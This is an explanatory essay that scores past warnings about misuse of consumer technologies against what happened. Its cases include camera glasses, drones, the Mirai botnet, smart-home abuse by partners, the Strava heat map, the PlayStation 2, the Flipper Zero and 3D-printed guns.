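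Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, objected in 2023 that the recording lights on such glasses are so small that "it would be shocking for a bystander to even notice it", let alone understand it. Making the light harder to cover with tape would not address her objection, because she predicted that bystanders would miss even an uncovered light.

The shut-off dealt with casual covering, but people began selling tampering services to get around it. BGR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders* reports on a 2026 investigation in which Stern found many people paying others to disable the light. In July 2026 Meta acknowledged the tampering and extended the shut-off to glasses with damaged or destroyed lights. It also removes advertisements for tampering services and takes legal action against sellers. The League was right that covering the light would be a problem,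 and its remedy made secret filming more difficult and more expensive. Nobody knows how many pairs have a disabled light, so nobody can say how much filming the remedy prevented.

On later models of Meta's glasses, the light stays off when the wearer uses the camera to ask the AI assistant a question, for example to translate a menu. A bystander who sees no light can therefore no longer conclude that the camera is off. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request, which is a reasonable worry. It promises to protect bystanders by other means, such as removing identifying information.

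In 2013, EPIC predicted "always on" recording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, relays a Financial Times report on Meta's prototype "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while this ran, though neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings. Meta has not announced such a product, so EPIC's forecast is still open.

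Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 525 people in China about the indicator light on camera glasses, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the light sufficient. About four in ten in each group said it was too small and easily overlooked. Everyone had first seen photographs of where the light sits and read what it signals, so a stranger on the street would probably be less likely to notice it or know what it means. The sample was highly educated, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses, so the survey is better evidence of people's expectations than of owners' behavior.

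Most bystanders (71.7%) and wearers (58.6%) also wanted a sound. Meta rejects a sound loud enough for bystanders to hear, calling it impractical. Wang and colleagues asked how reasonable it would be to record in six settings. Even for a gym full of strangers, wearers' average rating was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some secret filming may therefore come from people who see nothing wrong with it, and warnings about "creeps" don't describe them.

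### Seven million pairs

EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of camera glasses in 2025, about three times as many as in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Reports of secret filming soon followed. The Week's 2026 article describes wearers filming people without their consent in the street, at the beach and in private settings, and customers playing pranks on shop and service workers and posting the results. In August, a TikTok video spread of a woman confronting a doctor who wore the glasses during a consultation that required the patient to undress. EPIC's 2013 list included doctors' offices out of concern that a stranger's camera might capture patients, but it did not mention doctors wearing cameras.

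Few people seem to have expected the glasses to appeal to political filmmakers. The Columbia Journalism Review followed one, Jonathan Choe, who switched to his Ray-Bans to film unnoticed as he approached Skid Row, the centre of Los Angeles's homeless population. He said "the key is to just observe and blend into the woodwork".

The best-documented cases come from Paris. On 18 September 2026, The News International's *France probes smart glasses in sexual harassment and privacy cases* (2026) reported at least one criminal investigation, and prosecutors confirmed several four days later. Yaktu's *À Paris, des enquêtes après des femmes filmées à leur insu* (2026) lists the suspected offences as invasion of privacy and, where the man also touched the woman without her consent, sexual assault. In a common pattern described by the child-protection group e-Enfance, which had received about thirty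 reports, a man who makes videos for social media approaches a young woman, films her discreetly, tries to provoke or embarrass her, and posts the video.

EPIC's 2013 prediction closely matches these cases in its victims, its setting and the spread of the images online. It was less accurate about motive, because EPIC imagined men who secretly photograph women's bodies, whereas the men e-Enfance describes want a reaction that will entertain an audience.

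B.T.'s *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not name the brand of glasses. Meta is the most likely brand, since The Next Web's *Seven million cameras on seven million faces* (2026) puts its glasses' market share at 82%. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) reports further cases in Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States, but YAC News is a small outlet and its list needs confirmation.

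Comparing the thirty reports with the seven million pairs sold is misleading, because the reports are French and the sales are worldwide. A woman who never learns of a video also cannot report it, and even those who notice may stay silent. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, between 65% and 90% of bystanders, depending on the setting, said they would take some defensive action, mostly avoiding the camera. At most 13% said they would complain to the authorities.

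### Identifying strangers

In 2013, EPIC and members of Congress asked about glasses that could identify strangers. In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that the parts needed to do this were already on the market. They streamed video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, which combined a public face-search service with online records to find the names, and in some cases the home addresses, of people they passed. They did not release their code.

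The glasses contained no facial recognition. All the identification happened elsewhere, so a rule like Google's ban on facial recognition apps for Glass would not necessarily have stopped it. The demonstration proves that strangers can be named this way, so the forecast was right about what would become possible. It does not show that stalkers are doing it, and how often people use the technique to do harm is unknown.

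The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was working on facial recognition for its glasses. In March the Consumer Federation of America (2026) warned that this would help "scammers, blackmailers, stalkers, child abusers, and authoritarian regimes". WIRED also reported in 2026 that facial recognition code for the glasses had been written and then removed. The Federation's forecast depends on Meta releasing the feature, so it can't be tested until then. If Meta never releases it, the warning may have helped to prevent the harm.

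### The contractors who saw the footage

One serious harm came from a source most critics had overlooked. In 2026 a class action in California accused Meta of failing to disclose that contractors review videos from the glasses. Workers in Kenya who reviewed material to help train Meta's AI had allegedly seen people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, footage stays private unless the wearer shares it, but contractors may review what wearers share with Meta AI, after filtering meant to protect privacy.

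The early warnings came close to describing strangers watching videos from inside the wearer's own home. EPIC wrote in 2013 that Google would hold and analyse what Glass recorded. In 2021, Karissa Bell of Engadget noticed that "trained reviewers" could read transcripts of voice commands to Ray-Ban Stories, which correctly identified human review as the mechanism but applied it only to speech.

The contractors were doing their jobs, so this was not misuse in the sense of someone using the product against its stated purpose. Many of the people exposed were the wearers themselves or members of their households. Critics who considered only how a wearer might harm a bystander were unlikely to foresee this.

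### Does existing law suffice?

*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues against special rules for glasses. Every US state already has laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s. Phones can stream video all day without a warning light, and critics once raised similar fears about phone cameras. New York's courts bar visitors from wearing smart glasses, but they also forbid filming with a phone.

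Ambrose concedes that there is a black market in accessories that block the light, and suggests that governments act against them as they already do against signal jammers and licence-plate covers. That would probably take a new rule, and Ambrose also wants a comprehensive federal privacy law. Ambrose is therefore arguing that lawmakers should punish misuse and protect data without singling out glasses, which is a narrower claim than that existing law is enough.

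Camera glasses are harder to notice than phones, which weakens the comparison between them. The digital-rights group EFF says that makers design the glasses to pass for ordinary ones, and that even reviewers' friends failed to notice the cameras. The law also has gaps. Rules on recording conversations do little to protect a woman if someone silently films her on a beach. French law punishes recording someone without consent in a private place with up to a year in prison or a €45,000 fine, according to the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *智慧眼鏡偷拍惹議 法國檢察官啟動刑事調查* (2026), but the Paris complaints are about filming in the street.

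Authorities had taken little enforcement action over smart glasses by the summer of 2026. The G7 compendium lists a British trial scheme that admitted one app, a French promise to raise the subject internationally and an EU study of social acceptability, but no fines or orders. It also notes that the household exemption in European data protection law generally stops applying when someone posts recordings publicly. A man who posts his videos of women on TikTok therefore already has legal duties to them, at least on paper.

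In August 2026 HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint over Meta's glasses. The Paris investigations became public the following month, more than four years after Ray-Ban Stories went on sale in France. In Ambrose's favour, prosecutors needed no new law to open them, and sexual assault is a crime whether or not the offender wears camera glasses. Most of the glasses were also less than two years old, which partly explains why there were few fines. Existing law has a fair chance of working against men who publish their videos and can be traced. It is much less likely to work against a wearer who keeps the recordings private, because the victim may never know there is anything to report.

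### Google's rules for its new glasses

Google plans to return to the market on 10 December 2026 with glasses developed with Samsung and two eyewear companies. On 12 November, Izadi (2026), who runs the Google division responsible for the glasses, set out their privacy protections in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. Most of the protections respond to problems that had already arisen with Meta's glasses.

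Pogorelec (2026) describes the rules in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*. Sensors should stop the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. Google's advertising and shopping services ban the promotion of products that disable the light. When a wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about a scene, the glasses should remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google does not use those images to train AI or target advertising. Its app store bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time or to stream to social media, the two parts of the Harvard demonstration.

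Wearers must be adults and must agree not to record people without permission. Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms, but in most cases only the wearer will know about the violation. Pogorelec also cautions that the tamper detection and face removal are still design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

The removal of faces applies only to questions for Gemini. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* explains that photos and videos the wearer saves still show everyone in them. Google has explored sending a phone alert to people near a pair of glasses, much like the alerts for unknown AirTags. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, worried that such an alert could leave people asking, "What am I meant to do now?" People can look for an unknown tag and remove it, but if they learn that someone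 nearby is wearing the glasses, they can only leave or confront the wearer. Schroeder of EPIC pointed out that people may not feel safe confronting the wearer, or may not want to if the wearer is their boss.

### Scoring three generations

The table lists the warnings about each product and what happened. Glass never provided a test of the 2013 warnings, so the last column is also a test of those warnings.

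| Element | Google Glass (2013) | Ray-Ban Stories (2021) | Ray-Ban Meta (2023 onwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Secret filming and face identification: untested | Secret filming: shown to be easy, untested at scale | Secret filming: hit. Face identification: possible, frequency unknown. Contractors viewing intimate footage: mostly a miss |
| Who does it to whom | Harassers film women in public: untested | Wearers film bystanders: too vague to score | The 2013 warning about women: hit. Pranks on service workers: not specifically foreseen |
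| Scale | No number: cannot be scored | No number: cannot be scored | No number: cannot be scored |
| Timing | No date: cannot be scored | No date: cannot be scored | No date; criminal investigations in 2026, 13 years after the first warning |
| Safeguards | Ban on face recognition apps: untested | Light too small and easy to cover: hit | Light still overlooked, and some users disable it: hit |

The lack of dates in the warnings matters more here than it did for AirTags. EPIC's prediction about women would have looked like a false alarm in 2016 but looks correct in 2026. Suppose a forecaster had been asked every year from 2014 to 2026 whether prosecutors anywhere would open a case about secret filming with smart glasses, and suppose, as a simplification, that the answer was no through 2024 and yes in 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who trusted EPIC's warning and answered 80% every year would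 have a Brier score of 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. One who dismissed it and answered 10% every year would have scored 0.13.

The first forecaster understood the danger better but was wrong about when people would buy the glasses. Tying the forecast to sales would have solved this. For example, EPIC could have predicted that prosecutors in at least one country would open a case within two years of sales reaching a million pairs a year. Sales reached that level by 2024 at the latest, so the forecast would have been roughly right without anyone having to guess in 2013 when camera glasses would become fashionable.

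The missing date was less of a problem for designers. Eight years before Facebook sold its first pair of glasses, EPIC had explained that bystanders could not tell when Glass was recording, so designers had plenty of time to test whether people would notice a recording light.

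## What was foreseen and what was missed with drones and connected home devices?

EPIC described the main misuse of camera glasses years before it became common. Warnings were often less accurate for consumer drones, which are small remote-controlled aircraft that usually carry a camera, and for connected home devices, such as thermostats, locks, cameras and speakers that people control over the internet. Those warnings focused on spies, terrorists and hackers, but much of the later harm came from smugglers, careless hobbyists, former partners and companies' own staff.

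### What lawmakers feared from drones

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Future of Drones in America* (2013), the transcript of a March hearing, begins with worries about police surveillance. The chairman, Patrick Leahy, was also concerned about private owners, who could buy a small, quiet drone for a few hundred dollars and film with it unnoticed. *Drones will require new privacy laws, Senate told* (Lowy, 2013) reported legal experts' complaint that protections against aerial surveillance rested on court decisions from the 1980s. Senator Chuck Grassley did not want drones to reach a "harassing neighbor, child predator, stalker, drug dealer, violent criminal, or terrorist". That list covers most of the misuse that followed, but it was too general to guide specific precautions, such as whether a prison should buy nets.

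Leahy cited a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that as many as 30,000 small drones would be flying in the United States by the end of the decade. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2018 report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the number at about 1.2 million in 2017. The FAA's estimate may have left out hobbyists, but commercial users alone had registered about 99,500 drones by October 2017.

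By 2015 attention had moved to attacks, as in the House Homeland Security Committee hearing *Unmanned Aerial System Threats* (2015). Scott Perry opened the hearing by describing a failed 2011 plot to fly explosives into the Capitol and the Pentagon, and a drone crash on the White House lawn. He also mentioned foreign spies, and smugglers who might fly drugs into the country. Bonnie Watson Coleman, the senior Democrat, noted that nobody had yet witnessed an attack, and warned that unless the government assessed the risk, it would spend millions of dollars without knowing the real threat.

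Richard Beary, who led an international association of police chiefs, warned that the average drone buyer "generally has no aviation experience" and does not think twice about flying in controlled airspace, according to Defense Daily.

### Airports

The problem Beary described had already begun. GAO reports that the FAA received 233 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights from February through December 2014, and 2,185 in 2017. Most came from pilots, and the FAA could not verify most of them. When pilots claimed that a drone had hit their aircraft, investigators found that the cause was a bird, another object or structural failure. A hobbyists' association classed about 4% of the reports as near misses. Two researchers at Bard College, working from largely the same reports, found close encounters in 36%, because they also counted any drone within 500 feet of an aircraft and any evasive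 manoeuvre.

The steep rise in sightings did not continue. Quarterly figures in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) add up to 1,757 sightings between July 2025 and June 2026. That is fewer than in 2017, although the FAA had expected the number of drones to reach 2.9 million by 2022. The two series may not count exactly the same things, but extrapolating from the first four years would have predicted far too many sightings.

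A mistaken drone sighting can close an airport as effectively as a real drone. Gatwick, near London, halted flights over three days in December 2018, disrupting travel for about 140,000 passengers, and the police never charged anyone. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights in September 2025. After a nine-month investigation, the Danish police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*).

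The cost is uncertain too. The German Aerospace Center put the damage from 116 incidents at German airports at about €60 million. BB.lv's *Damage from Drones Calculated* (2026) dates the incidents to 2025, but Luftfahrtmagazin's *Drones at German airports* dates the data to 2024. German air traffic control had logged 144 drone flights in 2025 by late September, according to Urbancik's *Espionage or innocent hobby?* (2025). The federal criminal police counted more than 1,000 suspicious flights that year, according to Dockery's *Germany registers over 1,000 suspicious drone flights* (2025). These bodies count different things, so their totals can't be checked against one another.

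Much airport disruption also falls outside the definition of misuse, because a hobbyist who strays near a runway does not mean to harm anyone.

### Prisons

Smuggling into prisons by drone is deliberate misuse, and it had started before the 2015 hearing. In November 2013, police in Georgia arrested four people on suspicion of using a remote-controlled aircraft to fly tobacco into a state prison. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, announced in November 2015 that its geofencing software would cover prisons. The software uses satellite positioning to keep drones out of sensitive areas. DJI had therefore foreseen the harm and built a safeguard, but smugglers could use another brand or altered software.

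US federal prisons recorded seven drone incidents between November 2015 and December 2017, all involving contraband, according to GAO. The Bureau of Prisons began formal tracking only in 2018, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, so part of the later rise comes from better counting. The Washington Times (2020) reported 57 incidents for 2019, which the inspector general considered a large undercount. Fox News reported 479 for 2024 and said better detection technology had revealed the increase.

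Drone incidents at prisons in England and Wales rose by 43% in the year to March 2025, according to Great Yorkshire Radio's *Drone incidents in prisons rise by more than 40%*. HMPPS (2026), the prison service's annual statistics, records a 13% fall the following year. Each incident is a drone sighting by staff, whether or not the drone delivered anything. Drug finds rose by 1% in the year that incidents fell, so the fall is poor evidence that fewer drugs got in. The minister Jake Richards told Parliament that no comparable figures exist from before April 2020 (Richards (2025), in *Prisons*).

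The prison service was slow to respond to drone smuggling despite warnings. It spent only £67 million of the £97 million allocated for security investment in 2022–2025, according to The Independent's *New report says prisons are too slow to respond to drone smuggling*.

The table's yearly counts for British airports come from a freedom-of-information response to PoliticsHome. Its counts for British military sites come from Bulin's *In Britain, the number of drone flights near military bases has doubled* and Lrytas' *Prie JK karinių objektų* (2026), which give different figures for 2025. Nobody has established how many of the drones near the military sites were consumer models.

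| Where | Recorded incidents or sightings |
|---|---|
| Near US airports or aircraft | 233 (2014, from February); 1,218 (2015); 1,840 (2016); 2,185 (2017); 1,757 (July 2025 to June 2026, airports only) |
| UK airports | 43 (2023); 70 (2024); 83 (2025, to 9 October) |
| US federal prisons | 23 (2018); 57 (2019); 479 (2024) |
| Prisons in England and Wales, years to March | 1,196 (2024); 1,712 (2025); 1,497 (2026) |
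| UK military sites | 126 (2024); 250 or 266 (2025); 340 (year to August 2026) |

### War

Predictions of armed drones came true on battlefields. In January 2016, Abbott and colleagues warned in *Hostile Drones*, a report for a British think tank, that militants could turn commercial drones into weapons. That October, a drone rigged with explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and Islamic State was soon dropping grenades from quadcopters in Mosul. DJI responded in 2017 by extending its no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria.

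After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used large numbers of consumer drones to find targets and drop small explosives. DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but other buyers could still ship drones to the front. Perry and Watson Coleman had spoken of lone attackers, smugglers and spies. They were right about the kind of harm, but regular armies became far bigger users than terrorists in Washington.

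### Mirai

Early fears about connected homes were mostly about outsiders spying on residents. In 2012 someone posted links to the live feeds of nearly 700 home cameras made by TRENDnet, and US regulators took action against the company the following year. The most disruptive attack of the mid-2010s harmed people who did not own the devices.

In 2016, a program called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructed how it worked. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins. On each one it found, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, it sent the address and password to a server, which installed Mirai on the new device. That device then began its own search while it waited for commands.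 At its peak, Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices.

The people who controlled the devices could order them all to send traffic to one target until it failed. If 100,000 cameras each send 5 megabits per second (invented figures), the target receives 500 gigabits per second. An attack of more than 600 gigabits per second knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline in September 2016. In October another attack, on the internet company Dyn, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

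This kind of attack was foreseen. In 2012 an anonymous researcher used about 420,000 poorly protected devices to scan the internet, and published the results in 2013. In January 2015, 20 months before Krebs's site went down, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote in *Internet of Things* that attackers could assemble large numbers of connected devices for such an attack. They also gave the reason the harm would grow.

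XiongMai, a Chinese company whose components were in many of the devices, said after the Dyn attack that it had fixed the problem in products made since September 2015. It recalled some older ones from the American market. XiongMai may or may not have read the FTC staff's warning, but it had little commercial reason to act on one. As Schneier told Congress that November, neither the buyer nor the seller of an insecure camera bears the cost of the attack. An owner whose camera still works may never notice that it is flooding a website with traffic. Britain banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products in April 2024, more than seven years after the attack.

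### Partners who hold the password

In June 2018 Nellie Bowles of the New York Times published *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and others. One woman's air conditioner switched off by itself, another's front-door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Abusers were controlling the devices from their phones, sometimes after moving out. A month earlier, a British court had jailed Ross Cairns, who had listened to his estranged wife through the wall-mounted tablet that controlled the home's lights and heating.

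These men did not have to break into anything, because one person in a household usually installs a device and holds the main account, and anyone who logs in can control it. Freed and colleagues (2018) spoke to 39 survivors and 50 professionals for *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, a study of abuse through technology in general. They coined the term "UI-bound adversary" for an attacker who uses only a product's ordinary screens and buttons. Security researchers had concentrated on intruders who lack the password, so a lock that an abusive husband could control by logging in would still pass their tests.

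There had been early signs of misuse. In a widely shared Amazon review from around 2014, a man described using an internet-connected thermostat to chill the house where his former wife lived with her new partner. The story may be invented, but it matches the later cases almost exactly, and thousands of readers marked the review as helpful. Ur, Jung and Schechter (2014) also asked parents and teenagers about door locks and cameras that record comings and goings, and found that the two groups disagreed about how much parents should see. Neither the reviewer nor Ur, Jung and Schechter predicted widespread partner abuse, and it is unknown whether any maker changed a product because of the review or the study.

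No government publishes a count of smart-home abuse. Victims may also find the abuse hard to prove, since a thermostat that drops to 10 degrees at night could simply be faulty.

### Staff who listened to recordings

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to recordings from its Echo speakers to help improve the software. A reviewer might hear 1,000 clips in a shift. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 recordings from Google's assistant, including 153 that had started without the user giving the wake command. The Guardian then reported that contractors reviewing Siri recordings for Apple had heard medical conversations and people having sex. Apple suspended the reviews and later made them opt-in.

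In July 2015 the campaign group EPIC asked US authorities to investigate "always on" devices, including the Echo, for recording private conversations at home. EPIC was right about who would obtain the recordings, but its public warning focused on what companies would collect and gave much less attention to the people they would pay to listen. Such work had already been reported earlier that year, when Motherboard, VICE's technology site, covered an online worker's account of being paid to check strangers' phone commands.

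This gave Meta's critics a precedent, although neither it nor the later review of footage from Meta's glasses was misuse. After 2019, anyone assessing camera glasses with a voice assistant could have asked who would watch the videos.

### The Strava heat map

In November 2017 Strava, an app that runners and cyclists use to record their routes, published a world map of about a billion activities, on which popular routes glowed. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases. Foreign troops were almost the only people with fitness trackers in rural Afghanistan or Syria, so their jogging routes showed up as bright outlines on the dark map, whereas a soldier's laps in London would be hidden among those of thousands of other runners.

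Strava left out activities that users had marked as private and put no names on the map, which were sensible safeguards for individuals. A single run reveals little, but combining everyone's runs exposed places that were meant to be secret. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the map, so the documented harm is the exposure itself.

Some warnings came close to identifying the problem. In 2017 the journalist Rosie Spinks described in Quartz how strangers could see where she ran. In July of that year, GAO found that the US Defense Department's rules on connected devices, including fitness trackers, left some security risks unaddressed. Neither is known to have predicted that a combined map would expose bases. Soldiers abroad were best placed to foresee this because they knew that nobody else nearby was jogging with a tracker.

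Strava later hid routes with very little activity and showed street-level detail only to registered users. These changes did not protect people who posted runs under their own names. In October 2024 Le Monde used public Strava profiles to trace bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents.

### How the warnings score

The warnings below gave no usable number or date, so their scale and timing cannot be scored.

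| Outcome | Closest earlier warning | Kind of harm | Who does it to whom | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport disruption | Beary, 2015, after sightings had begun | Hit | Untrained owners: plausible, but most pilots unidentified | Not specified |
| Prison smuggling | DJI's no-fly zones, 2015, after early cases | Hit | Hit | Geofencing did not stop it |
| Consumer drones in war | *Hostile Drones*, 2016 | Hit | Militants: hit. Regular armies: mostly missed | Not scored |
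| Mirai | FTC staff, 2015 | Hit | Hit | Weak security: hit |
| Abuse by partners | Thermostat review, around 2014 | One anecdote, not a forecast | One anecdote, not a forecast | Not specified |
| Review of voice recordings | EPIC, 2015 | Recording: hit. Human listeners: mostly missed | Hit | Not specified |
| Strava heat map | Warnings about individual runners, 2017 | Miss | Miss | Miss |

### Treating a household member as the attacker

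Designers use threat modelling to work out who might attack a product, what the attacker can do and which defences would help. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) proposes that makers of connected devices include an abusive partner among the attackers. This changes almost every part of the analysis for a smart lock. A strong password stops a hacker, but the partner may have chosen it. A login code goes to his phone, and encryption makes no difference because he can read the data through his account. A log of door openings, which might help after a burglary, also lets him see when the victim came home.

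Levy and Schneier (2020) write in *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships* that attackers in these relationships are often in the same room as the victim, know the answers to security questions and can demand a password. AirTag alerts are likewise less reliable when the stalker knows the victim's passcode. Relationships also change, so a product has to be designed for couples who set it up happily and separate two years later.

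Nuttall and colleagues at IBM (2020) suggest in *Coercive Control Resistant Design* that products should make remote changes obvious. A thermostat could display "changed by phone at 02:14", so that a victim would not doubt her own memory.

Other remedies can also help the abuser. If any adult in a home can delete another's account, a woman can remove her husband after he leaves, but he can remove her before then. If both have to agree, either can block the removal. A reset button inside the house favours whoever is living there, so it helps her only once he has gone. Bowles's interviewees also feared that disabling a device could provoke the abuser. These proposals rest mainly on interviews and design analysis, and trials have not yet shown how much abuse they prevent.

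To foresee Mirai or the Strava problem, designers would have had to ask what someone could do with all the cameras at once, or learn from all the recorded runs together. Adding a partner to the threat model would not have revealed either problem, because the people at risk lived elsewhere.

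## Which feared misuses stayed small or came late?

AirTags, camera glasses and Mirai are well known because something went wrong with them. People who look for early warnings about these cases usually find some, and the warnings seem accurate in hindsight. They seldom look up warnings about products that never caused a scandal, so they miss most of the false alarms.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose critics warned about 69 of 100 new products, and ten of the 100 ended in scandal, including nine that critics had warned about. Someone who starts from the scandals finds that critics foresaw 90% of them, even though only 13% of the products critics warned about (nine of 69) ended in scandal. A maker deciding how seriously to take a new warning needs the 13% figure, which is barely higher than the 10% rate for all the products.

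The PlayStation 2, the Flipper Zero and the 3D-printed gun each raised fears of misuse that looked unfounded for years. Three famous cases cannot show how common false alarms are, but they help explain why a feared misuse may not happen.

### The PlayStation 2 as a missile part

Sony's PlayStation 2 games console went on sale in Japan in March 2000. In April, Japanese newspapers reported that the Trade Ministry had imposed export controls on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, parts of the console could process high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. Officials were apparently worried about "rogue states" that had military hardware but lacked advanced components. MacRumors' *Sony Playstation 2* (2000) reported that military analysts gave the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which has to "see"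 where it is going.

The ministry claimed that the console could be used in a weapon, but nobody said which country would try this or when. Widescreen Review reported that the ministry had classed both the console and its memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons".

Exporters needed a licence for more than $472 worth of such goods. A console cost $376, so a traveller could take one out of Japan but risked up to five years in prison for taking two. Sony's officials called the rules little more than extra paperwork. By 18 April the ministry was already simplifying them, as Hong (2000) reported. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*

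Sony eventually sold more than 150 million of the consoles, and there is no publicly documented case of one guiding a missile. The export controls did little to prevent this use, because from late 2000 a foreign weapons maker could have bought the console in an American shop.

The broader worry that civilian electronics would be used in weapons was justified. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles fired at Ukraine after 2022 found many ordinary commercial chips. But a weapons maker who can buy chips separately has little reason to pull them out of a games console. The US military did use consoles outside weapons. In 2010 the Air Force linked 1,760 PlayStation 3s to make a cheap supercomputer.

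### The Flipper Zero and car theft

The Flipper Zero is a palm-sized device that can read, copy and send many kinds of radio signal, used by hobbyists for play and by security firms for simple tests. On 8 February 2024, after a national summit on car theft, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a ban on "consumer hacking devices, like Flippers". The Government of Canada's *Federal action on combatting auto theft* (2024) named the Flipper Zero as an example of devices that thieves use to copy wireless car key signals.

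By then the Flipper Zero had been on sale for about two years, so Champagne was making a claim about current misuse rather than a launch forecast. He also implied that thefts would fall if shops stopped selling the device.

Security professionals rejected the claim within days. *Feds' plan to ban 'consumer hacking devices' to fight car theft* (Reevely, 2024) quotes Jason Keirstead of the security firm Cyware, who said a copied code is useless because cars of the past 25 years change their code each time the driver presses the button. Alex Dow, whose firm owns some of the gadgets, thought they might help with "very, very petty crime" but not with shipping cars overseas. EFF also considered the gadget impractical for car theft compared with specialised tools.

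By 13 February Champagne's spokesperson had narrowed the ban to "illegitimate actors". In May the minister's department, ISED, asked the public for evidence. Its *Consultation Relating to the Use of Radiocommunication Devices in Auto Theft* (2024) lists seven types of device but does not mention the Flipper Zero. It notes that the garage-door transmitters built into many newer cars can record and replay signals, so a ban on all devices that can do this would have covered some of the cars it was meant to protect.

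In June 2024 Parliament gave the minister the power to prohibit specified devices (Justice Canada, *Radiocommunication Act*). ISED's *Prevention of Auto Theft*, a briefing note from September 2024, still referred to developing "any restrictions". The Government of Canada's October 2025 report on its progress against car theft listed port inspections, police funding and data sharing, but no device ban.

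Car thefts in Canada fell anyway, by a third between 2023 and 2025. The *2025 Auto Theft Trend Report* (2026), from the Canadian insurance-crime body Équité Association, lists 53,382 stolen cars in 2021, 70,475 in 2023 and 46,999 in 2025. Thefts fell another 10% in the first half of 2026, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *Auto theft falls 10 per cent across Canada*.

The Flipper Zero probably contributed very little to the peak, though how much is uncertain. In an investigation for the broadcaster CTV, Woodward found that police near Toronto linked the most common method of theft to other devices, which look like tablets and are used by locksmiths and owners to program new keys. Amazon's Canadian site was still selling many of them. In TechRadar's *Your car could be at risk* (2025), the Flipper Zero's maker says it knows of no officially confirmed theft involving one. The company has an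 interest in saying so, and such thefts are hard to confirm because thieves usually take their tools with them. One man Woodward interviewed had video of thieves using a portable device in his truck, but he expects never to learn what it was.

The harm feared from the Flipper Zero may still arrive late. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Trade of ‘Flipper Zero’ Tech to Break into Cars* reported that hackers were selling software that lets the device unlock many car models. One source predicted that "Kia Boys will be Flipper Boys by 2026", referring to young people who steal poorly protected cars for joyrides.

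That forecast included a date, and so far there is little sign that it has come true. According to TechRadar, the software could unlock car doors but not start engines. WSB-TV's *Car theft ring hit 25 vehicles with hacked key tool, warrants say* (2026) reported that police in Georgia accused two men of stealing at least 25 cars in nine weeks, allegedly with a handheld key programmer. But unlocking a car also lets thieves take what is inside, and a count of stolen cars misses those thefts.

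### Printed guns

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the first widely shared design for a gun made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Senator Charles Schumer of New York warned that terrorists, felons and abusive spouses could now "open a gun factory in their garage", and that metal detectors would miss the weapons. The State Department had the files taken down within days, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

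Schumer gave no number and no date. For years very little happened, and then police began to find printed guns more often.

| What the authorities counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Home-made guns of all kinds that US police recovered and traced | 1,629 (2017); 19,273 (2021); 27,232 (2022); 27,490 (2023) |
| Printed guns recovered at crime scenes in 20 US cities | 32 (2020); 325 (2024) |
| Printed guns recovered at crime scenes in New York City | 33 (2023); 123 (2024) |
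| Home-made guns of all kinds seized in New York City | 10 (2020); 293 (2025); 199 (2026, to 10 August) |

The first row comes from *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by ATF, the US firearms agency. It covers all home-made guns, not only printed ones, and most of the early ones were pistols assembled from commercial kits. ATF attributes part of the rise to police learning to recognise home-made guns. The figures for printed guns alone come from police data collected by Everytown, a gun control group, and reported in WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). They grew about 79% a year, from a very low base.

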